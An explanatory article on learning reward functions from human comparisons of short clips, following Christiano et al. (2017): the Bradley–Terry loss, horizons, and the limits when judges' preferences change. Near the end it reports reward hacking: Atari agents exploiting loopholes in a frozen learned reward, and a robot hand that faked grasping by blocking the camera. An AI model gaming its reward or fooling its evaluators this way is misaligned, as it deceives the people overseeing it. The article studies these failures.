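# Learning rewards from comparisons of short clips: the method of Christiano et al. (2017) and what it learns when human preferences change

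## Rewards, trajectories and horizons

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Usually a programmer writes the rule for calculating the reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) derived the reward from human judgements instead. They showed people pairs of short videos of a program's behaviour, asked which was better, and fitted a reward function to the answers. They used that function to train programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Developers have since applied the approach to language models, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

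Each of those short videos is a *clip*, a stretch of the program's observations and actions that somebody watches. Christiano and colleagues call it a "trajectory segment", and other authors call it a "snippet". The person who compares clips is the *judge*, who may or may not be someone the program's behaviour affects.

Suppose a judge watches a recording of a robot clearing a table. At first she wants nothing broken, and she approves of how slowly the robot handles each glass. After a minute she is bored and would rather have the job finished. She then watches a second recording, in which a quicker robot chips a cup, and she picks the second. If someone had asked her ten seconds into the first recording whether she preferred careful work to quick work, she would have said yes. The computer stores only that she preferred the second recording to the first. The fitting procedure uses this comparison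 as evidence of how much she values careful handling, with no record of when she valued it.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) think it plausible that, if a judge's preferences change while she watches a recording in the 2017 method, she scores all of it by the preferences she has at the end. Their remark is informal and concerns clips as long as the agent's entire task. What a learner learns in such a case depends on several quantities that are easy to confuse.

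### Agents, rewards and returns

An *agent* is a program that acts in an environment. At each time step, it receives an *observation*, such as a frame of a video game, and responds with an *action*, such as a joystick move. Its *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions, or into probabilities of actions. Running a policy produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of observations and actions (o₀, a₀), (o₁, a₁), and so on. A clip is a piece of a trajectory.

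Many authors write *state* where Christiano and colleagues write *observation*. The state is the full situation, and the observation is the part the agent receives. One frame of Pong shows the ball's position but not its direction, so state and observation can differ even in a simple game.

A *reward function*, r, assigns a number to each step, given the observation and the action. The *return* is the total of those numbers along a trajectory. Most methods count later rewards for less, by means of a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

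return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The *value function* gives the expected return from each state onward if the agent follows its policy. The value is an expectation because both the environment and the policy may involve chance.

A robot needs four steps to cross a room and plug itself in. Each of the first three steps has a reward of −1 for the energy it uses, and the fourth has a reward of 10. Because nothing is random, the value at each step is the discounted return from that step onward.

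| Step | Reward | Weight at γ = 0.9 | Weighted reward | Value from here on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 4.58 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 6.2 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.81 | −0.81 | 8 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.729 | 7.29 | 10 |

Without discounting, the return is 7, and with γ = 0.9 it is 4.58. Each value equals the reward at that step plus 0.9 times the value one row down, so the first is −1 + 0.9 × 6.2 = 4.58. A robot that stays put earns 0 forever, so crossing the room is the better policy. With the same rewards but γ = 0.3, the return from crossing is −1 − 0.3 − 0.09 + 0.27 = −1.12, so staying put is better.

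### Three lengths that share a name

People who work on these methods say "horizon" for more than one thing.

*Clip length*, k, is the number of steps the judge sees. A clip of the robot's first two steps contains rewards of −1 and −1, which add up to a *partial return* of −2, but leaves out the later reward of 10. A two-step clip of the motionless robot has a partial return of 0. A judge who compared the two clips by partial return alone would prefer the motionless robot.

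*Episode length*, H, is the number of steps that count toward the agent's total reward. In the example, H is four. Carroll and colleagues call H the horizon and add up the reward over it with no discount.

The *effective horizon* of an agent with discount factor γ is 1/(1 − γ) steps, the sum of the weights 1, γ, γ², … on successive rewards. An agent with γ = 0.9 therefore gives the future roughly as much total weight as an undiscounted agent that looks 10 steps ahead. When γ is close to 1, a reward at the effective horizon still has a little over a third of the weight of an immediate reward, and the weights keep shrinking gradually beyond it.

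In the 2017 experiments, the agent's effective horizon was more than three times as long as the clips the judges saw. For the simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues used 1.5-second clips, which came to between 15 and 60 steps depending on the task, and a discount factor of 0.995. By the formula, that discount factor gives an effective horizon of 200 steps, or 5 to 20 seconds of movement. The Atari clips ran for 25 steps, about 1.7 seconds, and the discount factor of 0.99 gave an effective horizon of 100 steps, nearly 7 seconds.

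Episode length is harder to specify. Many standard environments stop when the robot falls over or the player dies, and an early stop reveals information about the task even to an agent that sees no reward. Christiano and colleagues wanted human feedback to be the only guidance, so they removed variable-length episodes. For the robots, they replaced the early stop with a penalty that the agent had to learn. In the Atari games, they reset the game as usual but did not signal the end to the agent. This turned play into one continuous episode, so H has no definite value for those agents.

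### Why ask people at all

In Pong, the score can serve as the reward. Christiano and colleagues give scrambling an egg and cleaning a table as examples of tasks with no ready-made reward. The programmer would have to define success as a function of the robot's sensor readings. An agent trained on a rough formula often maximises it in a way that leaves the person dissatisfied.

Medicine poses a different difficulty, because a treatment planner that uses rewards needs a number for a patient's death, as *Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) notes, citing earlier work by Fürnkranz and others. Any such number is fairly arbitrary, and finding out how it affects the resulting policy takes trial and error. In swarm robotics, the application that motivated *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), designers can describe what the swarm should do without knowing what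 reward would make a single robot do its part.

A person who can do the task could demonstrate it instead. Few people could steer a body with many joints and no resemblance to their own, but judging its movements takes less skill. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, compare the judge to a sports coach, who cannot perform at the athlete's level but whose feedback still helps the athlete improve.

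Deep reinforcement learning may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, so having a person grade all of it is impractical. With a learned reward function, the judge labels only a small sample and the function scores the rest.

### The methods that came before

Christiano and colleagues took their style of question from a 2012 paper by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, and their overall plan from another group. Wilson and colleagues show an expert two short runs from the same starting state and ask which is closer to the behaviour the expert has in mind. The runs are typically much shorter than the task: 10 steps in most of their tests, and 300 in a bicycle simulator, where 300 steps cover only a few seconds of riding. They assume that the answers reflect a target policy, whereas the 2017 method assumes a reward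 function. A run scores well if its states and actions stay close to those the target policy would have produced from the same start. Their expert was a program that already knew the target policy, so the results provide little evidence about how people would answer.

The plan to learn a model of someone's preferences and then improve the agent against it follows the work of Akrour's group. In *APRIL*, the expert ranks a whole trajectory against the best one so far, the system updates its model of the expert's preferences, and the agent demonstrates a new trajectory. One test was the mountain-car problem, where a car must reach the top of a hill and a trajectory can run to 1,000 steps. About 15 rankings, again from a simulated expert, were enough to match a method that starts from an expert's demonstration.

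So the expert answers few questions, but each requires a lot of watching. A judgment of a 1,000-step trajectory also doesn't show which steps it was based on, and Akrour and colleagues acknowledge that an expert may like or dislike a trajectory because of some fragment of it. In their 2014 paper, they add that long demonstrations make ranking errors more likely. They also object that Wilson's short runs require someone to know in advance which starting states are worth examining.

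Christiano and colleagues took short clips from whatever the agent was doing, so the two clips in a pair generally begin in different states. This makes comparisons harder to interpret but removes the need to reset the system to a chosen state. They estimate that they gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group, with less than ten times the human effort.

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes TAMER, an older framework that uses live feedback. A trainer watches the agent at work and signals approval or disapproval. The agent learns to predict this signal and picks the action with the highest prediction, without adding up future approval. Knox and Stone argue that it doesn't need to, because an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects before responding to it. In the 2017 method, by contrast,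 the judge's verdict is taken to reflect the rewards inside the clip, and the agent works out long-term consequences by adding up predicted rewards over many more steps.

### One reward function behind the answers

Christiano and colleagues give an exact definition of what it would mean for a reward function to explain a judge's choices. A reward function r *generates* the preferences if the judge prefers clip 1 to clip 2 whenever

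r(o₀¹, a₀¹) + … + r(oₖ₋₁¹, aₖ₋₁¹) > r(o₀², a₀²) + … + r(oₖ₋₁², aₖ₋₁²),

where the raised numbers indicate the clip. The method fits an estimate, r̂, whose sums over clips predict the judge's choices, with some allowance for mistakes.

The inputs to r are an observation and an action, so the formula has no term for who is judging, on what day, or how much she has watched. If a single r determines the answers, then apart from mistakes, every judge gives the same verdict on the same pair of clips at any time. Christiano and colleagues note that an unweighted sum also describes a judge who does not mind when in the clip things happen. The judge at the cleared table does not fit this description, because r would have to favour careful handling over speed to match her view at the start, and speed over careful handling to match her view at the end.

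Some earlier researchers recognized this kind of problem. Knox and Stone conjectured, without testing it, that a trainer's standards rise as the agent improves, and they wanted learning algorithms that could follow a "moving target". A later method, COACH, uses a similar idea. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) describes COACH as interpreting feedback as how much better or worse an action is than what the agent currently tends to do. A trainer can therefore praise an action early on but respond to it with little or no praise once the agent is competent.

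Akrour and colleagues state explicitly in their 2014 paper that a user can change his mind and that several users may answer during one run. They treat both as noise. When two demonstrations differ in value by less than some margin, their model treats the answer as partly random, and the margin can vary from one answer to the next. This keeps a few contrary answers from ruining the estimate. But the model still estimates a single utility function, so it counts a sincere change of mind as an error.

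The 2017 paper mentions a reward function that changes during training. This refers to the estimate r̂, which shifts as new comparisons come in, not to a change in what the judge wants.

According to Carroll and colleagues, existing alignment methods assume a "single, static reward function." They illustrate the difficulty with a user, Alice, who tells an AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, for the sake of her health. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. One can record both instructions accurately and still not know which one the assistant should follow.

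The assumption that a judge's preferences stay fixed is probably close enough to true within a 1.5-second clip of a hopping robot, since the judge hardly has time to want something different. It seems less likely to hold for a recording that lasts minutes, or for a judge who labels clips for hours.

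## How the 2017 method learns a reward from comparisons

The judge works while the agent trains. Christiano and colleagues use two neural networks, one for the policy and one for the learned reward r̂, and three processes that run at the same time:

1. The policy acts in the environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more of the reward that r̂ predicts.
2. A selection step picks pairs of clips from the resulting trajectories and sends them to the judge.
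3. Supervised learning refits r̂ to the comparisons gathered so far.

These processes run at the same time. According to *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the OpenAI blog post that accompanied the paper, a judge spent less than an hour teaching a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, while the agent accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience.

The first clips come from an untrained policy, which moves more or less at random. These clips supplied a quarter of all comparisons for the robots and the first 500 for the Atari games. For the Atari games, the researchers also trained the reward network on early answers for 200 passes before they began training the policy, because a policy that starts out on an untrained r̂ may settle into bad behaviour and never leave it.

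### Training a policy on a moving reward

At each step, the program computes r̂(o, a) and passes it to the learning algorithm as the reward, in place of the game score. Because r̂ changes with every refit, the same action in the same situation can earn 0.8 early in training and 0.1 later.

This is why Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust the probabilities of actions. Other researchers had already used these methods with changing rewards. They used A2C for the Atari games and TRPO for the robots. Both are *on-policy*, meaning that they learn from experience the current policy has just produced and then discard it. An *off-policy* method keeps old experience and learns from it repeatedly, so after a refit it would still be learning from rewards that an outdated r̂ had assigned.

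However, on-policy methods need far more experience than off-policy ones. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) switched to an off-policy method and recomputed, or relabelled, every stored reward whenever r̂ changed. An earlier follow-up by several of the 2017 researchers, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), stored experience without rewards and computed them with r̂ when needed. More recent methods such as *PRIMT* (2025) still use relabelling.

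TRPO limits how far the policy can move in a single update and relies on that limit to keep the agent exploring. If the reward changes after the policy has narrowed to a few actions, the agent may no longer try the ones that have become worthwhile. Christiano and colleagues therefore changed the *entropy bonus*, a small extra incentive for keeping actions varied, and left every other setting at values known to work for ordinary rewards.

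They also normalised the output of r̂ to an average of zero and a fixed standard deviation, 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari. Ibarz and colleagues note that deep reinforcement learning is very sensitive to the size of rewards, and fixing the spread allowed the 2017 team to keep the same learning rates as with the real game score. They could shift and rescale the reward freely because comparisons give little information about where its zero lies, and multiplying all rewards by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged.

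### What the judges saw and what they were asked

The judge watches two short clips and says which is better, that they are tied, or that he or she can't tell. The program discards pairs marked "can't tell" and stores every other answer as a triple (σ¹, σ², μ), where σ¹ and σ² are the clips and μ divides one unit of preference between them. μ is (1, 0) if the judge prefers the first clip, (0, 1) if the judge prefers the second, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie.

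A tie is evidence that two clips are about equally good, whereas "can't tell" is no evidence about either. In the pendulum task, where a pole should point upwards, contractors were told to expect many ties, because the pole would have fallen in both clips, and many "can't tells", because the pole would be off the screen.

Most of the judges were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. Their instructions were to pick the clip in which better things happen, and to decide only on "events you actually witness in the clip." For each robot, a sentence or two defined "better". For the one-legged Hopper, for instance, the first priority was movement to the right, and height broke ties. Before judging Atari clips, contractors had to play the game for five minutes, because a short clip often doesn't show what a game is about.

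Paired clips generally start from different situations, so one clip of Space Invaders may begin with three lives left and the other with one. Contractors were instructed to ignore this difference, as well as how the agent had got where it was and whether it had reached a more advanced level. They were to treat a clip as average play if the agent had died before it began, and as definitely bad if they saw the agent die.

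A contractor who follows these rules judges a clip by what happens inside it, as the fitting procedure assumes. The contractor gives no credit for a strong position at the start and no penalty for trouble just after the clip ends. The answers therefore partly reflect the instructions, and a judge without them might answer differently.

### From answers to rewards

When a reward function generates a judge's preferences, the clip with the larger sum always wins. Real people are less consistent than that, so Christiano and colleagues fit probabilities. Write S₁ for the sum of r̂ over the steps of the first clip and S₂ for the sum over the second. The predicted probability that the judge prefers the first clip is

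P(1 over 2) = exp(S₁) / (exp(S₁) + exp(S₂)).

This is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which two statisticians published in 1952 to estimate scores from paired comparisons. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(S₁) gives 1 / (1 + exp(S₂ − S₁)), so the probability depends only on the difference between the sums. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

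If the predicted rewards sum to 3 for the first clip and 2 for the second, the predicted probability that the judge picks the first clip is exp(3) / (exp(3) + exp(2)). That is about 20.1 / (20.1 + 7.4), or 0.73.

The fit then adjusts r̂ to make the recorded answers as probable as possible. It does so by minimising the *cross-entropy loss*, which is a sum over all stored comparisons:

loss = −Σ [ μ(1) log P(1 over 2) + μ(2) log P(2 over 1) ].

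When the judge prefers one clip, only one of the two terms in the loss remains. If she picks the clip with the sum of 3, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If she picks the other, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31, and the fit adjusts r̂ more. For a tie, each term counts by half, and the loss is lowest when the two sums are equal. *PrefMoE* (2026) still presents this formula, this loss and the equal split for ties as the standard background for such methods.

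When the judge picks a clip that r̂ gave a 0.73 probability of being preferred, the loss from that comparison pushes the predicted reward up at every step of that clip and down at every step of the other, with strength 1 − 0.73 = 0.27. In a 25-step Atari clip, the step when an enemy ship explodes gets the same push as each of the other 24 steps, when nothing happens. The network can learn to tell these steps apart only from many comparisons, because frames with explosions appear more often in the clips that judges prefer.

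### Allowing for careless answers

Human judges sometimes press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious, but the Bradley–Terry model predicts almost no mistakes when the gap in reward between two clips is large. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume a 10% chance that the judge answers at random. In the example, the predicted probability becomes 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 0.71.

That hardly matters for close pairs but matters a great deal for lopsided ones. The table shows the loss when the judge picks the clip with the lower sum.

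| Gap between sums | Chance of picking the higher clip | Same, with 10% random answers | Loss if she picks the lower clip | Same, with 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 1.31 | 1.23 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 3.05 | 2.38 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.95 | 10.00 | 2.99 |

The adjustment limits the loss from any one answer to about 3. Without it, a single mistake on an obvious pair would add as much loss as dozens of well-predicted answers, and fitting would distort r̂ to reduce that loss.

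### Guarding against overfitting

A neural network can memorise a few hundred answers without learning what they have in common. The 2017 method holds back about 37% (1/e) of the comparisons to test each reward network on answers it was not trained on. It also adds a penalty on large weights, known as ℓ2 regularisation, and adjusts the penalty's strength to keep the loss on the held-back answers between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the training answers. A higher ratio suggests memorising, so the method strengthens the penalty. For the Atari games, the researchers also used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

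The learned reward is usually the average of three networks' outputs. Each network trains on its own random sample of the stored comparisons, drawn with replacement, so some comparisons appear more than once and others not at all. The program normalises each network's output before averaging so that the network with the largest numbers does not dominate.

The program also uses the three networks to choose which pairs to show the judge. It draws about ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs, has each network predict the judge's choice, and sends her the pairs on which the predictions vary most. Suppose the networks predict that she will prefer the first clip with probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 for one pair, and 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 for another. The averages are the same, but the first pair is more useful to ask about because the networks' predictions differ after training on the answers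 so far, and a new answer will show that at least one network is wrong. For the second pair, all three networks rate the clips as about equally good.

Christiano and colleagues call this a crude approximation, and in some of their tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random. The ideal is to ask the question whose answer is expected to improve the agent most, but finding it would require averaging over everything the agent might do after each possible answer. Ibarz and colleagues dropped the method in 2018 because they found it slower than random choice and no more effective. Lee and colleagues kept it as one option and also tried asking about the pairs whose predicted preference was closest to 50–50, which would favour the second pair in the example.

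### What the comparisons leave open

If judges choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, the usual fit recovers the true scores given enough data, a result for which *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) cites a long line of statistical work. However, it recovers them only up to an added constant, as *ResponseRank* (2025) notes, and only if the comparisons link the clips through both wins and losses. If one clip wins every comparison it is in, raising its score always improves the fit slightly, so no finite score is best.

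The method infers the sizes of the rewards from the judge's inconsistency. If she picks one clip 73% of the time, the gap between the two clips' summed rewards is 1, and if she picks it 95% of the time, the gap is 3. A judge who never erred would reveal only which clip was better. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, show that this can be too little to determine the best policy. For example, an agent might choose between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning 11 or losing 10. A perfect judge would rank a clip of the win above the safe option and the safe option above the loss, whether the win was worth 11 or 9. But the gamble is worth +0.5 on average if the win is 11 and −0.5 if it is 9, so the best policy differs.

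Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove a more general version of this contrast. With unlimited data and noise of exactly the right form, comparisons between clips of every possible length would determine the reward for every transition that can occur. They stress that this result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, and human errors may well have a different form. It also requires comparing clips of different lengths, including a single step against an empty clip.

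The 2017 method compares clips of equal length, k steps each. Adding a constant c to the reward at every step raises both sums in a pair by c × k. The difference between the sums stays the same, so the predicted probability and the loss do too. The comparisons therefore can't show whether a typical step is worth −1 or +1, however many are collected.

Whether this matters depends on how episodes end. For example, an agent might be able to reach a goal in either 4 or 10 steps, with a reward of −1 per step.

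| | Quick route (4 steps) | Slow route (10 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | −4 | −10 |
| Add 2 per step, episode ends at the goal | 4 | 10 |
| Add 2 per step, every episode lasts 10 steps | 16 | 10 |

In the third row, the agent that arrives early waits at the goal and collects 2 for each of the remaining six steps. The quick route still has the higher total, because the constant adds 20 to both routes. In the second row, the constant favors taking longer to reach the goal, and an agent that could avoid the goal forever would do so. Knox and colleagues found that without a workaround, rewards learned from summed clips performed catastrophically in grid worlds where episodes ended at a goal.

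Normalisation would make this worse. With an average reward of zero, many steps have negative rewards only because of where zero was set. If falling over ended the episode, a robot whose expected rewards were below average could get a higher total by falling on purpose.

Christiano and colleagues removed variable-length episodes for a different reason, to keep early endings from revealing the task. The documentation for imitation, a software library for learning from human demonstrations and preferences, gives two examples. In CartPole, a standard test in which a cart balances a pole, the episode stops when the pole falls. An agent that gets the same positive reward for every step will learn to balance the pole, because a longer episode earns more reward. In MountainCar, the episode stops when the car reaches the top of the hill, so an agent that gets the same negative reward for every step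 will learn to drive there. A reward-learning method can therefore succeed at either task by getting only the sign of the reward right. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, includes two environments to test for this. Every step is worth +1 in one and −1 in the other, so an algorithm with a built-in bias towards ending episodes early does well only in the second.

The Atari screen was another possible leak because it shows the score. Christiano and colleagues covered the score with a black rectangle in all seven games. They also covered the speedometer in the racing game Enduro and the count of remaining enemies in BeamRider.

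### What the model assumes about the judge

The method adds up rewards step by step, so the reward for one step cannot depend on the rest of the clip. Such a sum can still reward a backflip. For comparison with the learned backflip, OpenAI published a reward function that its researchers had written by hand. Among other things, it multiplies the robot's backward rotation speed by a factor that grows with the robot's height, so it can score a flip moment by moment. But a sum of this kind cannot express a request for one flip followed by standing still unless the observations show whether the robot has already flipped.

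The instructions given to contractors for the robot arm, whose tip should stay near a target, also fit an additive reward, but they narrow down its shape. Under these instructions, being near for a while and far for a while is worse than staying at an intermediate distance throughout. Suppose the tip spends half of one clip at distance 0 and half at distance 2, and spends all of another clip at distance 1. If the reward is minus the distance, both clips average −1 per step. If it is minus the square of the distance, the first clip averages −2 and the second −1, which agrees with the instructions.

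The sum gives each step in a clip the same weight, although the agent discounts future rewards. The mismatch is modest over clips this short. With the discount factors from the 2017 experiments, the last step would have a weight of 0.79 instead of 1 in a 25-step Atari clip, and 0.74 in a 60-step robot clip. Christiano and colleagues say it would also have been reasonable to discount within the clip, or to estimate the judge's discounting from her answers. Both options still assume that the judge weighs moments by a fixed rule.

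The learned reward also depends only on what has just happened. For the robots, r̂ takes the current observation and action, and for Atari it takes the last four frames, about a quarter of a second of play. Four frames are enough to show a ball's direction but not whether the player wasted the previous ten seconds. Christiano and colleagues mention that a recurrent network, which carries information forward from step to step, could score a whole history. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023) uses such a network when the observations are images. A recurrent network could help with a judge who cares about what the agent did earlier, but it would help less with one who has become bored, unless her boredom follows predictably from what she has watched.

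The model treats human errors as random. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for methods of this kind, notes that its version of the 2017 fit does not account for systematic bias in the person who answers. If a judge regularly misreads depth on a flat screen, the fit learns her mistake as a preference. The model also cannot represent circular preferences. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that people may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A when a different feature stands out in each comparison. No three sums of reward can be ordered that way, so the fit has to treat at least one of the answers as an error.

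Finally, the loss adds up all comparisons as though they came from one person whose preferences never change. Suppose two judges label the same pair of clips many times, each giving the same number of answers, and one always prefers the careful robot while the other always prefers the quick one. The best fit gives both clips the same sum, as it would for a single judge who had no preference. The same happens if one judge switches from careful to quick halfway through the labeling. Carroll and colleagues describe the result as a mixture across people and across their states of mind, and the comparisons alone may not be enough to separate that mixture. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that when judges differ, no finite set of pairwise choices can identify how preferences are distributed among them, and that identifying this distribution requires rankings of three or more options.

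## What the 2017 experiments found

Most of the 2017 experiments used tasks that already had a reward function, so the researchers could hide it from the agent, train on people's answers, and then use it to score the agent. Christiano and colleagues compared three sources of guidance on each task. In the first, people compared the clips. In the second, a program replaced the people and always picked the clip with the higher reward. In the third, the agent received the task's reward directly at every step, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

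Each stored answer is a *label*, and an answer from the program is a *synthetic label*. The program makes no mistakes and its criterion never changes, so synthetic labels test the method in the case where one fixed reward function actually determines every answer.

Each task had only one run with human labels, whereas the results for each synthetic setting are averages over five runs for the robot tasks and three for the Atari games. Reinforcement learning results vary a lot from run to run, so a small difference between the human and synthetic results is weak evidence that one kind of label works better.

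### Eight simulated robots

The robots ranged from a cart balancing a pole to a four-legged walker called Ant. People gave 700 labels for each task, and the program gave 350, 700 or 1,400. One of the researchers labeled the robot arm and running Cheetah tasks instead of the contractors because time was short.

With 700 labels, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight tasks, though they improved less steadily. Depending on the task, getting the same result as with synthetic labels took the same number of human labels or up to about twice as many.

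With 1,400 synthetic labels, the agents did slightly better than agents that received the hidden reward. This is surprising because the labels contain no information beyond that reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward may be easier to learn from, since it also credits behaviour that usually leads to reward. In the conference version of the paper, they add two other, more mundane possible explanations, a change in the relative scale of the rewards or the bonus for varied actions.

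On the Ant task, human labels clearly beat synthetic ones. The researchers told the contractors to judge clips first by whether the robot stood upright, and to use speed to the right only to break ties. The synthetic labels came from the hidden reward, which also included a bonus for staying upright, but a less useful one. The contractors therefore judged by a different and better standard, which came from the researchers' instructions. The result is some evidence that two sentences of English can beat a hand-written formula, but little evidence that the contractors knew something about walking that the formula left out.

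### Seven Atari games

People gave 5,500 labels for each Atari game. For the synthetic labels, the paper's text gives the same numbers as for the robot tasks: 350, 700 and 1,400. This looks like a mistake, since the next lines discuss results with 3,300. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues replaced A2C with DQN, an off-policy algorithm, and listed their scores beside the 2017 scores for 3,300 and 5,500 synthetic labels.

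| Game | 2017, 3,300 labels | 2017, 5,500 labels | 2018, 3,400 labels | 2018, 6,800 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 10,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| Breakout | 20 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Enduro | 0 | 0 | 1,400 | 1,600 |
| Pong | 20 | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Q*bert | 5,000 | 13,000 | 7,800 | 5,800 |
| Seaquest | 800 | 1,200 | 800 | 1,000 |

On BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 synthetic labels were enough for the agents to match ordinary reinforcement learning or come close. On Seaquest and Q*bert, the agents learned more slowly but eventually performed nearly as well. They never matched ordinary reinforcement learning on Breakout or Space Invaders, though they often cleared the first level of Space Invaders.

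On most games, human labels did as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. Christiano and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the gap. Contractors make mistakes, and different contractors labelling the same run may be inconsistent. Contractors also worked at uneven rates, which could concentrate the labels on a narrow range of situations. When contractors disagree, a single reward function is being fitted to several people's conflicting judgments, but with only one human-labelled run per game, the experiments can't show how much of the gap this caused.

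In Enduro, a racing game, human labels worked better than synthetic ones. An agent that presses buttons at random hardly ever overtakes a car, so it rarely earns any reward to learn from. Agents trained on synthetic labels scored 0, and A3C, the algorithm from which A2C derives, also struggled with the game's own reward. Human judges tended to favour any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their labels beat A3C. The 2018 scores support the explanation that the human judges helped the agent explore. DQN scored 1,600 with synthetic labels alone, so those labels contained enough information, and DQN did not need the judges' help with exploration.

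In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid to change the colour of its blocks. The agent trained on human labels never beat the first level, and the researchers suspected that short clips of the game are confusing to judge. Later evidence indicates that this is only part of the explanation. In the 2018 study, a reward learned from contractors' labels missed fine distinctions within 25-step clips, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two, but it tracked the game score well over 1,000 steps. The 2018 agent also started from an expert's demonstrations, which helped greatly in Q*bert. The 2017 agent may have failed partly because it seldom reached situations worth comparing.

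### Behaviours with no score

The researchers also taught three behaviours that had no reward function, and did the labelling themselves. The Hopper robot learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat after 900 comparisons. The Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg after 800 comparisons, in under an hour. In Enduro, an agent learned to stay level with other cars instead of passing them after about 1,300 comparisons, although changes in the background disrupted this behaviour.

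The researchers had no hidden reward to measure success, so they judged it by watching videos. For the backflip, they could also compare the result with the flip that a hand-written reward function produced. OpenAI reports that this function took two hours to write, and that its flip worked but was much less elegant than the learned one. The people who made this judgement had written the function and had also designed the method of learning from comparisons.

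Contractors took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison, and each experiment with human labels needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. A full set of 5,500 Atari labels covers at most 275,000 steps of play, about half a percent of the 50 million steps in a run. For an Atari game, Christiano and colleagues estimated that computing cost about $25, for a day on a rented machine, and that 5,000 labels cost about $36, for five hours at the US minimum wage. Since people's time already cost about as much as computing, they concluded that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns.

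### Removing one part at a time

Christiano and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the method one at a time to find out which mattered. They used synthetic labels for these tests, 700 per robot task and about 5,500 per game. With the same number of labels, the method did much worse when it used single frames instead of clips.

In another test, the program reported the total hidden reward of each clip, and the network learned to predict that number. A number contains more information than a comparison, yet comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks. This is probably because the rewards varied widely in size, which made the totals hard to predict, while a comparison only requires the right order. On the Atari games, where the researchers had limited every reward to between −1 and 1, neither scores nor comparisons consistently worked better. The researchers had chosen comparisons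 mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores.

The researchers tested choosing pairs at random, which did better on some tasks, and also tested using one reward network instead of three. A single network provides no other predictions to compare, so this version also had to choose pairs at random, which meant the test changed two things at once.

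Gathering all the labels at the start of training caused the clearest harm. In Pong, agents trained this way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played endless rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves. An untrained agent misses most balls, so its clips presumably contain plenty of evidence that missing is bad and little about how to score. As the agent improves, it reaches situations that no label covers, and r̂ has to extrapolate.

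The full method collected new comparison labels throughout training, but at a decreasing rate. In the Atari runs, the rate fell to half its initial level after 5 million frames. The reward network trained on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that new ones kept enough weight. By the end of a run with 5,500 labels, it was therefore no longer using the first 2,500.

Ibarz and colleagues tested the same point by freezing finished reward networks from successful runs and training new agents on them from scratch. This did not help significantly in any game, even though a finished reward should make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents found loopholes that raised the predicted reward while the game score collapsed. With continued labelling, judges could mark down such behaviour once it became common, and the researchers saw only temporary drops in the score.

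### The hand that seemed to grasp

In another experiment, described in OpenAI's blog post, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp objects learned instead to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

Judges can only judge what the video shows. If a real grasp and a false one look the same, they get the same label, r̂ learns to reward both, and the agent settles on whichever is easier. Continued labelling helped against the loopholes in the Atari games because the judges could see that something was wrong. With the same camera view, however, judges would have kept approving the false grasp, so the remedy had to change what they saw.

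The eight robot tasks contained a milder form of this problem. Their standard reward functions penalise large torques, the twisting forces at the robot's joints. A viewer can't see torques, so Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty from the hidden reward. The reported scores therefore don't penalise large torques.

### Repeating and extending the work

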